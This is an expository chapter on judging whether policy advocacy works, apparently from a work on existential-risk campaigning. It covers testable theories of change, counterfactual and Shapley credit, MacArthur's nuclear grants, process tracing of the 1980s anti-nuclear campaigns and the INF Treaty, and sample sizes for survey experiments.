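A theory of change can be tested when each step has a measure and a result that would count against it. In the earlier hypothetical example, a documentary failed to win a law on screening DNA orders. The campaign's organisers could have written down the following before filming.

| Step | Measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials learn that suppliers need not check orders | Twenty officials answer the same questions before and after a briefing | Most knew already, or still cannot describe the gap |
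| Officials have a workable rule to adopt | The ministry asks for draft wording or a cost estimate within a year | Nobody asks |
| Large suppliers stop opposing a compulsory rule | Suppliers tell the ministry in writing which terms they accept | Their trade body rejects every version with penalties |
| Parliament makes checks compulsory | The law covers every supplier and pays for inspectors | Ministers settle for a voluntary code |
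| Suppliers check their orders | Inspectors place harmless test orders that ought to raise an alarm | As many test orders get through as before |
| Dangerous DNA becomes harder to buy | Inspectors place the same test orders abroad | Foreign suppliers fill them |

The organisers would have learned early from the third row about the industry's objections, which helped to defeat the bill. The first row could have saved them the cost of the film, if officials already knew about the gap and were waiting for a rule they could defend. Organisers should also write down what they will do if a result is bad, such as changing the target or stopping. They should take care in choosing when to expect some results, because a bill may fail to appear in the second year only because no policy window has opened, whereas officials can ask for draft wording even in a quiet year.

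A campaign can score well on signatures, press mentions and meetings without changing any decision. A petition mostly records people who agreed before they saw it. A press mention may be hostile, or may reach nobody who decides anything. The number of meetings shows how hard a campaign's staff worked, but officials may agree to meet even when they have already made up their minds. Campaigners are tempted to use these counts because they are easy to collect and nearly always go up. All three are useful for managing staff.

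Surveys can mislead too. A member of the Legal Priorities Project ran an eleven-week course for about sixty law students in Nairobi, some of whom at first found concern for the far future "almost ridiculous". He told Bliss that by the end they rated people in the far future as the cause that deserved most concern. The students may have changed their minds, but they were answering their own teacher. It would have helped to survey a similar class that had not yet taken the course, and to survey these students again a year later.

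Lawyers also face the temptation to count a defeat as a success, because a lawsuit can have value even when it fails. The project's internal documents list ways a lost case might still help, for example by educating the public, attracting money or strengthening a bargaining position. These effects are real, but the list is so long that nearly any defeat could qualify. A group that expects a lost case to attract donors should say so beforehand and state how much it expects to raise.

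### Counterfactual arithmetic

Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of becoming law without a campaign and a 45% chance with one. The campaign deserves credit for the five-point increase, not for the whole law. Out of 100 such campaigns, about 45 would end in a law. Assuming that campaigning never causes a bill to fail that would otherwise have passed, about 40 of those laws would have passed anyway, so the chance that the campaign made the difference for any one of them is 5 in 45, or about 11%. By the same reasoning, a campaign that raised a bill's chance by five points did as much good, on average, whether the bill passed or failed.

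This can change which campaign a group should choose. If the same staff could raise the chance of another, equally useful bill from 5% to 15%, they should work on that one. It will probably fail, which would make their annual report look worse, but on average the work would do twice as much good.

The 40% is the weak point, because nobody can observe it. If the true figure was 45%, the campaign achieved nothing, and if it was 35%, the campaign achieved twice as much as its organisers thought. Organisers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can ask several people outside the campaign for forecasts before it starts and use the whole range of answers. Forecasts made after the vote are much less useful, because once a law has passed, it soon seems inevitable.

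Many campaigns affect when a law passes more than whether it passes. An evaluator can compare the two effects by counting the expected extra years the law is in force. If a law will last 20 years, adding five percentage points to its chance of passing is worth 0.05 × 20, or one expected year. If the law was certain to pass, getting it passed a year earlier is also worth one year, provided its end date stays the same. If the law lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points for each year it is in force, either campaign lowers that chance by 0.02 percentage points in total, or 1 in 5,000. Someone who credited the campaign with the whole law would claim 20 times as much. Some years may also be worth more than others. An earlier start matters more if the hazard is growing fast and the extra year comes before the hazard arrives.

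A group's contribution is harder to calculate when several groups worked for the same law. Imagine that a bill has a 40% chance with no campaign, still 40% if either of two groups works alone, and 50% if both do, perhaps because one has the expertise and the other has the contacts. Each can truthfully say that the chance would have been ten percentage points lower without it. A funder who adds up their reports will count 20 points, although the two together added only ten. If instead either group alone would have raised the chance to 50%, and the second added nothing, the same method gives both of them zero, because removing just one would not have changed the chance.

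A standard way to divide the credit is the Shapley value. An evaluator imagines the groups joining one at a time, works out how much each adds when it joins, and averages that amount over every possible order. In the first example, each group adds nothing if it joins first and ten points if it joins second; the reverse is true in the second example, so each group's share is five in both. The shares always add up to the total the groups produced, which here is ten points.

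However, a fair share of past credit is a poor guide to the next grant. A donor deciding whether to keep funding the second group needs to know what would happen if it closed. Closing it would lead to a loss of ten points in the first example and no loss in the second. The lawyers in Bliss's study avoided part of this problem by considering the combined effect of all the groups working towards a goal, which also gave them less reason to compete for credit.

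### The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear grants

Between October 2014 and June 2020, the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations that worked to reduce nuclear danger. Its goal was to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. Under its theory of change, research, advice to officials and unofficial talks between rival countries would help stabilise the world's nuclear agreements by 2025, and governments would then negotiate a deal on the materials by 2030.

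The foundation hired the consultancy ORS Impact to check whether this was happening. For *Nuclear Challenges*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) interviewed and surveyed grantees, interviewed officials, analyzed what members of Congress said about nuclear weapons, and compiled a scorecard of the bills they supported. Wherever they could, they checked grantees' claims against what officials told them.

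They found good evidence for the first steps. Grantees had produced credible proposals, officials had read and valued them, and some of the proposals had led to decisions. The clearest case was a plant in South Carolina meant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had argued for years that it was dangerous and wasteful, and the government closed it in 2018. But its expected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, which would have been a strong argument for closing it even without the grantees. Congress then put money into making plutonium cores for bombs at the same site.

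The later steps looked much worse. Two of the evaluators' four measures of stability (the number of nuclear-armed countries and the number of weapons) had not worsened, but the evaluators found no link between this and the grants. The United States had also left the nuclear deal with Iran, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. The evaluators saw no clear path from the grants to either the 2025 or the 2030 goal.

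Their data also show how simple counts can mislead. The number of members of Congress who regularly discussed nuclear issues online rose from 17 to 27 between 2016 and 2019, but most of the 27 took positions that undermined the agreements the foundation wanted to protect. Grantees had strong contacts in the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, but President Trump and his closest officials made the most important decisions.

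The foundation also paid for nuclear specialists to work in congressional offices. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted one introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. But a senator who asks for a nuclear specialist probably cares about nuclear weapons already, and Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how far the specialists influenced their hosts. The foundation could have learned more by assigning specialists at random among the offices that wanted one, as researchers do in field experiments with legislators.

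At the end of 2020 the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field but set aside another $30 million for a closing project, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Valerie Chang, who ran the programme, said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the reason was the lack of a path to the final goal. The evaluation was one of several inputs to the decision. The foundation describes it as a test of one strategy with its own deadlines, and it did not judge nuclear advocacy in general.

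Scholars and practitioners in arms control called the exit a big blow at the worst possible time. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. One grantee had told the evaluators that a slow death for the Iran deal was better than a quick one. The evaluators called such results "palliative", meaning that they slow a decline. After Trump's election the foundation had shifted money towards this kind of work, but it did not significantly change the outcomes it expected. Grantees were therefore trying to limit the damage while the foundation still measured them against a plan for historic progress. Early in 2021, weeks after the decision, the United States, under a new president, and Russia extended New START for five years, which the evaluators had thought doubtful.

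The foundation still deserves credit for publishing a goal with dates and acting when the evidence went against it. Its evaluators could not tell whether the theory was wrong, conditions were bad or there was too little data. A measure of how much worse things would have become without the grants might have distinguished between the first two explanations, but nobody had set one up in advance.

### Judging advocates over time

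Teles and Schmitt recommend judging an organisation by its skill over many years. MacArthur's grantees look better by that standard, because they used several of the opportunities they got.

An example supports the case against judging groups by a single campaign. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing, and a skilled group doubles it to 20%. If a funder starts out thinking a group is equally likely to be skilled or useless, one defeat should lower the chance that it is skilled only from 50% to 47%. Ten defeats in a row should lower it to 24%, and three wins in ten campaigns should raise it to 78%. Because skilled groups still lose 80% of the time, a funder who drops every group that loses once will drop most of the skilled ones.

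Judging a group by its record over many campaigns has weaknesses. Ten national campaigns may take twenty years, and by then most of the staff who ran the first will have left. Until the record is long enough, a funder must rely mostly on insiders' opinions. A patient funder can also keep excusing failures while waiting for the next policy window. An organisation may be very good at getting laws passed but choose ones that do little to lower the risk.

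Funders could get more evidence in the same time by asking advocates for forecasts. A group that claims to understand a parliament should be able to say how likely it is to get a hearing, an amendment or a minister's support within six months. Dozens of such forecasts would show within a year or two whether the group's judgement is good, long before it has won or lost enough campaigns to tell. Forecasts would test only part of the group's skill, since people who forecast accurately may still be bad at persuading others.

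### Who decides what counts as success

All these methods assume that somebody has already chosen the goal. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that a small and unrepresentative group has chosen it for everyone. Both worked in the field, at two of its main research centres in Oxford and Cambridge.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize the field's most influential definition of existential risk, which treats a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology as a catastrophe in the same class as extinction. Under this definition, if people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major technical progress, that would be a disaster comparable to a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this. They trace the definition to three beliefs: that humans should develop into something better, that the total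 amount of wellbeing is what matters morally, and that the far future should dominate present choices. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. Much of the field's money also comes from a few technology billionaires. They say these facts don't make the beliefs false, but do make it risky to rely on them alone.

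The simplest reply is that advocates need no special philosophy to oppose an engineered plague that would kill everyone, since almost any moral view would call it terrible. This is right, and Cremer and Kemp would agree, since they call the study of global catastrophes vital. But it justifies only part of the field's work. People who all want to avoid extinction can still disagree about how much present welfare, freedom or research to give up to prevent it, depending on how much they value the far future.

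Some of the advocates Bliss interviewed replied that present opinion is a poor guide, because voters neglect unlikely disasters and future people have no vote. One said that following the norms of people alive today might be "almost irresponsible". This is why advocates should sometimes argue with the public, but ignoring it is dangerous because nobody can ask future people whether their self-appointed representatives are doing a good job. Several of the lawyers doubted that they could claim to represent future people at all. They preferred more modest aims, such as protecting future people's basic needs and leaving them free to make their own choices.

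Others accept the criticism and want to broaden the movement. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, about 76% of respondents identified only as white and about 70% as male. The lawyers told Bliss that some diplomats from poorer countries resist proposals on existential risk because these draw attention away from problems their people already have. The Legal Priorities Project has supported new groups in such countries, including the Nairobi course. Recruiting more widely helps, but students have little chance to change the goal when their agreement is the measure of a course's success.

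Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how a catastrophe could happen from the question of what future humanity ought to have, and discussing policy choices more democratically. Advocates can easily make the separation by naming an event in their goal, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's people, instead of a vision of the future. Democratic discussion takes more time and may produce an answer they dislike. In the DNA campaign, the organisers would need to ask researchers in small laboratories, who would bear the cost and delay of screening, to help set the terms before the bill is drafted.

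## Judging whether a campaign caused a change: nuclear arms in the 1980s

Few past campaigners wrote down in advance what would count as failure, so evaluators have to infer their effect from diaries, minutes, polls and dates, all of which are plentiful for the nuclear campaigns of the 1980s. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles that the press nicknamed Star Wars. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. During the decade Americans held a huge march against nuclear weapons, watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and heard from Carl Sagan that a nuclear war could freeze the Earth. Supporters of each have claimed some credit for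 the change.

### Process tracing step by step

Evaluators begin with a claim specific enough for evidence to disprove, such as "Reagan would have opened talks on long-range missiles later without the peace movement." "The peace movement helped to end the Cold War" is too vague because it fits almost any set of facts. Next they list rival explanations, including mundane ones such as a shortage of money. Before looking for evidence, they write down which letters, dates or votes they would expect to find if each rival were right. Finally they weigh each finding by how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another.

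The last step matters most, because evidence can fit a claim and still not support it. If any president would have worried about nuclear war in 1983, proof that Reagan worried is not evidence of what made him worry.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. After each finding, the evaluator multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if the claim is true ÷ chance of the finding if it is false)

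In the table below, the evaluator starts out 20% confident that a campaign changed a minister's mind. All the figures are illustrative.

| Finding | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if the evaluator finds it | Confidence if it turns out not to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister knew of the campaign before deciding | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| In private minutes, the minister gives the campaign as the reason | 20% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
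| The minister's speeches became friendlier that year | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |

The claim has to pass the check in the first row, which political scientists call a hoop test. A minister who had never heard of the campaign can hardly have given way to it, so failing the check nearly rules the claim out, while passing it helps only a little because most ministers hear of most large campaigns. The private minutes are a "smoking gun". Finding them raises the odds from 1 to 4 up to 20 to 4, but not finding them proves little, since ministers rarely explain themselves so frankly on paper. The friendlier speeches barely move the estimate. A few findings could both prove a claim and rule out its rivals, but BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, warns that such evidence is rarely available.

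Evaluators often count the same evidence twice, for example by treating a memoir as confirmation of the diary its author copied from. Another common mistake is to assume that only one explanation can be right. Public pressure might have worked partly by giving Reagan a political reason to act on views he already held. If so, evidence that he held those views is not evidence that the pressure had no effect.

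### From build-up to treaty

The INF Treaty covered land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, mostly Soviet missiles that could reach Western Europe and American ones based there. The Soviet Union began deploying a new model, the SS-20, in the 1970s. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to install 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. Large crowds marched against the plan in Bonn, London and other capitals in the autumn of 1981. That November Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviet government refused, as several of his officials had expected. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out.

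Reagan then changed his tone. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, he stressed that ordinary Americans and Russians shared an interest in avoiding war. The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, and Gorbachev took office two months later. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan nearly agreed on sweeping cuts, but Gorbachev would accept them only with limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Reagan refused. On 28 February 1987, Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles. The treaty that followed was close to the zero option of 1981. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles under it, and the United States gave up 846.

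An evaluator therefore has to explain both why Reagan became more willing to talk in 1983 and 1984 and why the Soviet government made large concessions between 1985 and 1987. Most of the late concessions came from the Soviet side, and something that influenced Reagan may have had no effect there.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The Freeze began with a short proposal that Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote in 1980. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, all at once and under inspection. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported the proposal in some polls, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to such an agreement. On 12 June 1982 between 500,000 and 750,000 people marched in New York, and some estimates reach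 a million. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and ten states voted on it that year. All but Arizona approved it.

Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a Freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. It passed one on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149, after opponents had weakened it with amendments. The resolution was not binding, and three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate blocked the Freeze that October by 58 votes to 40. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the Freeze.

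The Freeze clearly affected public opinion and the political agenda, but it is harder to say whether it changed any decision. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can push an American government into arms talks by making voters care about the subject, giving members of Congress who want talks more allies, or supplying officials with usable proposals. The timing is consistent with his argument. Reagan had been president for more than a year without opening talks on long-range weapons when he proposed them in May 1982, close to the Freeze's peak. Talks began on 29 June, seventeen days after the New York march.

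The claim passes the hoop test of dates, but an administration that always meant to negotiate after starting its build-up might have chosen the same summer. Better evidence comes from interviews with officials that the historian Lawrence Wittner conducted for *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), the last volume of his history of the disarmament movement. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told him that the White House had taken the Freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and to its chances in the 1984 election. McFarlane had no obvious motive to flatter the protesters, and the worry he described would have given the White House a reason to open talks. But he was speaking years later, and the White House may have responded to the movement by improving its publicity without changing its policy.

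The evidence is much weaker for the treaty itself. Forsberg's proposal would have stopped new American missiles from going to Europe but left the Soviet SS-20s where they were. The treaty removed both and did not cover long-range weapons. By 1987 the Freeze had lost most of its strength. It may already have made arms talks politically necessary, as a supporter could argue, but that would explain Reagan's willingness to talk, not Gorbachev's concessions.

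### *The Day After* and its audience

The American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The film follows families in and around Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear attack and the sickness and looting that follow. About 100 million people watched it, more than had watched any previous television film. Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who thought of it, got the idea before Reagan was president, from a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. He described the film as apolitical. ABC dropped a reference to the new missiles in Europe, but the film-makers turned down help from the Pentagon, which had insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war.

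Freeze groups treated the broadcast as free publicity. One activist told the *New York Times* that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for their cause. The groups organised viewing parties, sent out discussion kits and trained local members to give interviews. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives attacked the film because they also expected it to sway the public. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted an "ignorant public hysteria".

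Researchers also prepared for the broadcast, so the evidence about what viewers thought is unusually good. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans that night, before the film began and after it ended. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed, and the one surprise was a small rally behind President Reagan. The researchers also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new wave of activism. In *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the film and likewise reported only limited effects on policy views.

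*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found much more, partly because the researchers asked about other things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving it lower and had less wish to survive it. They also felt less able to do anything to prevent a war, but were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched it. Schofield and Pavelchak think the controversy in the newspapers had its own effect.

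These results can all be true, because a frightening film can make people think about a danger without changing their minds about the remedy, and most Americans already had an opinion on the remedy. Overpeck describes two politically active families who watched the film for a television news programme. The family that supported nuclear deterrence called it propaganda, and the family that supported the Freeze called it a slap in the face for the complacent. Campaigners also have reason to be cautious about stated intentions. Many respondents told an interviewer that they planned to act, but there was no sign of a lasting movement in the counts of calls and letters.

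National polls show a similar pattern. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a master's thesis, collects survey questions from the whole decade. The share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June 1983, 59% in September and 60% in December. Most of the rise came before the film, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. By then 86% worried at least a little, so the question left little room for a further rise. Answers to a different question did change. In a survey on 8 December, 18% named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, compared with an average of 9% for the year, though 52% named the economy.

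The film may have caused that jump, but Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks on 23 November, three days after the broadcast, and that alone could have put nuclear war on more people's minds. Any survey that finished after the walkout could reflect the effects of both events. The same-night telephone survey avoids this problem, but it measured people only within hours of the film, before they had talked it over with anybody.

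William Adams, one of the researchers on the same-night survey, later ran a similar study of a film with the opposite message. *Amerika*, which ABC showed in 1987, imagined the United States under Soviet occupation. Before the broadcast, 45% of his sample thought the country spent too much on its armed forces and 15% thought it spent too little. Among those who then watched, the figures were 42% and 15%. The EPPC (1987), a conservative institute in Washington, published a commentary that compared this result with the one for *The Day After* and said the expected effect was missing in both cases. Two films are a small sample, but they had opposite messages and large audiences, and neither changed many minds about policy.

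### Reagan's diary

A film can also work by reaching one person. Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the public saw it. In *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983), written that day, he called the film very effective and said it "left me greatly depressed". Because he wrote this privately on the same day, it is very good evidence of what he felt, but it is weak evidence that the film changed his policy. He could have found the film depressing without intending to change anything.

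Suppose an evaluator is 20% confident that the film changed Reagan's nuclear policy (the numbers in this example are illustrative). She judges that he was twice as likely to record such a strong reaction if the film changed his policy as if it did not. This raises her odds from 1:4 to 2:4, or a probability of 33%. She then reads that Reagan resolved to do everything possible to have a deterrent and prevent a war, and that he kept insisting that the new missiles go to Europe. She judges this half as likely if the film changed his policy as if it did not, so her odds return to 1:4. Her confidence is back at 20%, but it would have stayed at 33% if she had read only the sentence about his being depressed.

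Other evidence from the same weeks counts against a large effect. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that his officials would use the film as a reason to continue what they were already doing. The technology site Gizmodo, which has published his entries on the film, concludes that he thought it vindicated his tough policy. George Shultz, the secretary of state, made this argument on ABC straight after the broadcast. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. He also reports, from Reagan's memoirs, that Reagan ordered faster work on missile defence, which most Freeze supporters opposed, after realising that people in both armed forces thought a nuclear war could be won.

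Craig (2023) disagrees in *The Day After*, an article named after the film. He argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". He is right that the rhetoric changed, and the January 1984 speech came only three months after the Camp David viewing. But since the start of September, the Soviet air force had also shot down the airliner, Reagan had attended a briefing, which he called sobering, on the American plan for nuclear war, and some Soviet commanders may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for a real attack. In the same diary entry of 18 November, Reagan wrote that the Soviet leaders seemed afraid of attack and that somebody ought to reassure them. The war scare and the briefing explain that thought at least as well as the film does.

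Reagan had also begun to change before he saw the film. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, a statement he and Gorbachev adopted jointly in 1985. In February 1983 he had a long private talk with the Soviet ambassador, which Shultz had arranged. If these were the first signs of the new policy, the film cannot have started the change, though it may have made him more determined. The Freeze could still have influenced him, since he gave the radio address while the movement was growing fast and used it to speak directly to people who protested against nuclear war.

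Powell repeats a well-known story that Reagan, after his negotiations with Gorbachev, sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying that the film had played a part. A genuine telegram would have changed this assessment, because it would be nearly conclusive evidence of the film's influence, although Reagan, a former actor, might only have been complimenting Meyer. But Meyer said in 2010 that the story was a myth that grew out of a letter from a friend. His denial is more believable than a confirmation would have been, because the story makes his own film look important.

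### Nuclear winter

In 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, calculated that fires after a nuclear war would put enough smoke into the air to cut sunlight at noon by at least half, perhaps for weeks. Sagan and four colleagues then modelled what this would do to temperatures. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures dropped to about −25°C. If they were right, people in a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit could still starve.

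After a private review by other scientists in April 1983, Sagan described the findings on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with tens of millions of readers, almost two months before *Science* published the paper on 23 December. A conference opened in Washington on 31 October, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow and a public relations firm to promote it. Other scientists objected that Sagan had publicized the findings before the paper was published and that the model was too simple, and some of his later predictions about smoke and climate failed. In a box headed "something you can do", the *Parade* article also asked readers to write to Reagan and to Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader. Powell notes how small this remedy looks beside the danger.

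There is little sign that the campaign changed American opinion. The share of people who thought a nuclear war likely peaked in 1982, at an average of about 40% across the polls that Powell collects. It was slightly lower in 1983 and did not rise that autumn. The subject did reach the political agenda, since Congress held a hearing on nuclear winter in March 1985, but holding a hearing takes little commitment.

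Beard and Bronson go much further, suggesting that this may have been when scientists' concern about existential risk most directly influenced world policy. In their account, Sagan and his colleagues helped build opposition to the Strategic Defense Initiative, inspired the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and kept both governments negotiating on long-range weapons. Their main testimony comes from Gorbachev, who told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been "a major influence" on ending proliferation. In a 2000 interview, he said that the Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

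These remarks deserve some weight, because Gorbachev made the decisions and did not have to mention Sagan. But they are far from conclusive. He made both after the treaty. We have the 1988 remark only second-hand, and a Soviet leader visiting or hosting an American president had reason to praise a popular American scientist. By 2000 he also had a reputation as a peacemaker to protect, and people who have done something admirable tend to remember admirable reasons for it. Minutes from before the test halt in which Gorbachev or an adviser gave nuclear winter as a reason to stop testing would be stronger evidence than both remarks together.

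The test halt may also have been meant to embarrass the United States. It began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and a leader with that aim would have chosen that date whatever he believed about nuclear winter. The Soviet leaders of 1984 also knew about nuclear winter, and their own scientists had taken part in the Moscow link and run a similar model, but they did not halt testing. Knowledge of nuclear winter therefore cannot by itself explain why Gorbachev did, although he may have been more willing to listen.

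### Rival explanations of the INF Treaty

Historians and political scientists have offered four main explanations for why the arms build-up gave way to a treaty. Each predicts some evidence that the others do not.

| Account | What ought to exist if it is right | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure forced governments to negotiate | Officials who worried in private about protests and elections | McFarlane's interview, the timing of the 1982 talks, the zero option | The missiles went to Europe anyway, and protest had faded by 1987 |
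| Soviet and Western scientists persuaded Soviet leaders | Proposals that passed from scientists to Gorbachev before he adopted them | Scientists' advice on testing and missile defence | Advisers outside science gave similar advice |
| The Soviet economy was failing and a new leader saw it | Private complaints about cost, and concessions soon after the change of leader | Gorbachev's warnings to colleagues in 1986, the timing of the concessions | The INF missiles cost little compared with the whole Soviet military |
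| Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons | Signs of this before the protests, and offers that his own advisers disliked | His offers at Reykjavik, aides' recollections | He also built new weapons and refused limits on missile defence |

Wittner makes the broadest case for public pressure, arguing that protest around the world restrained Reagan and gave Gorbachev ideas and allies. The best support for the claim about Gorbachev comes from notes of a Politburo meeting on 26 February 1987. According to the notes, he argued for separating the missile talks from the dispute over missile defence partly because the step would impress public opinion abroad. He said this privately to colleagues two days before he announced the decision, which makes it much stronger evidence than anything he said in retirement. It does not show that Western campaigners had persuaded him of anything, since he may simply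 have wanted to win over their audience.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists influenced Soviet arms policy through the contacts between Soviet and Western researchers that grew out of Pugwash and similar groups. During the Soviet test halt, American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site, which showed that the Soviet government would allow foreign inspection on its territory. Soviet physicists who talked regularly with Americans also advised Gorbachev that he could defeat a missile shield cheaply and need not build one himself. If he believed them, he could safely stop making a treaty depend on limits to Reagan's programme.

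At a forum in Moscow in mid-February 1987, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, publicly urged the government to separate the two questions. Gorbachev did so two weeks later, but the timing doesn't show that Sakharov persuaded him, because several people were giving Gorbachev the same advice that month. Alexander Yakovlev, a close political adviser, recommended the same step in a memo of 25 February, after talks with visiting American politicians, including Henry Kissinger. The decision would look much the same whichever of them Gorbachev had listened to. Evangelista's account is more convincing about inspection and the test halt, where the scientists did something that nobody else could have done.

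The economic account explains why a Soviet leader would want to spend less on weapons. According to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev warned colleagues before the Reykjavik summit that the country could not afford a new arms race and would lose it. But the economy had been stagnating for a decade under leaders who kept building missiles, so poverty alone cannot explain the timing. The change of leader can, which is why most accounts of the period give Gorbachev a large role. An evaluator can test his importance by asking whether there would have been a treaty by 1987 if the Politburo had chosen one of the older candidates in March 1985. Few historians think so. It is much less clear whether there would have been a treaty with Gorbachev but without the Freeze.

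Reagan's convictions matter in a similar way. At Reykjavik he discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, which alarmed many of his advisers and allied governments. Martin Anderson, a former aide, traced Reagan's interest in missile defence to a 1979 visit to an underground command post, where Reagan learned that the United States had no means of stopping even one missile. A president without these convictions might have heeded his advisers' warnings and rejected Gorbachev's offer in 1987. The aides' recollections are open to the same doubt as Gorbachev's, because the aides admired Reagan, but the summit records do not depend on memory.

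Many of Reagan's supporters also argue that the build-up itself produced the treaty. Reagan believed that only the arrival of American missiles in Europe would bring the Soviet Union back to serious talks. The new Pershing II missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet leaders badly wanted to be rid of them. If Reagan's supporters are right, a treaty would have been less likely had the European protesters stopped the deployment, because the United States would have had nothing to trade. This explains why Gorbachev found the deal attractive. It fits less well with the years just after the missiles arrived, when the Soviets walked out of the talks and deployed more missiles of their own. It also leaves open whether a leader like Gorbachev would have made the same cuts without the threat.

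Several of these causes played a part in the zero option. Reagan's officials drew it up in 1981 partly to answer the marchers in Western Europe, and some of those officials liked it because they thought it would never happen. Six years later Gorbachev, for his own reasons, accepted something very close to it, and Reagan, who disliked nuclear weapons, agreed despite the doubts of some of the people around him. The protesters probably deserve some credit for the offer, although most of them dismissed it as a trick at the time.

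## Testing messages with surveys and experiments

Advocates can test a film or leaflet before releasing it by running a survey experiment, in which they show it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups' answers. They can't measure the effect *The Day After* had in 1983 this way, because nobody can observe how that year would have gone without the film. An online panel can supply a thousand answers in two days, so even a fairly small campaign can run a survey experiment.

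### How a survey experiment works

Researchers recruit participants and use a computer to assign them to groups at random. One group reads the message, another reads nothing or something unrelated, and everyone answers the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the estimated effect. Random assignment matters because people who already worry about nuclear war may be more likely to watch a film about it. Assigning people at random puts similar numbers of worried people in both groups and lets statisticians calculate how large a difference chance alone would usually produce.

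If the comparison group reads nothing, the effect may come from reading about the subject at all rather than from the warning. Careful researchers also preregister their studies, recording their questions and predictions before they collect any answers. Otherwise they could ask twenty questions and report only the one that showed an effect.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the organisers of the hypothetical DNA-screening campaign want to know whether a leaflet raises support for compulsory checks from 50% to 53%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

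n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in favour without and with the leaflet. The 1.96 sets a standard that a leaflet with no effect would meet only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,350, so the organisers should plan for some 4,400 people in each group. For a ten-point rise, from 50% to 60%, about 400 per group would be enough, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect.

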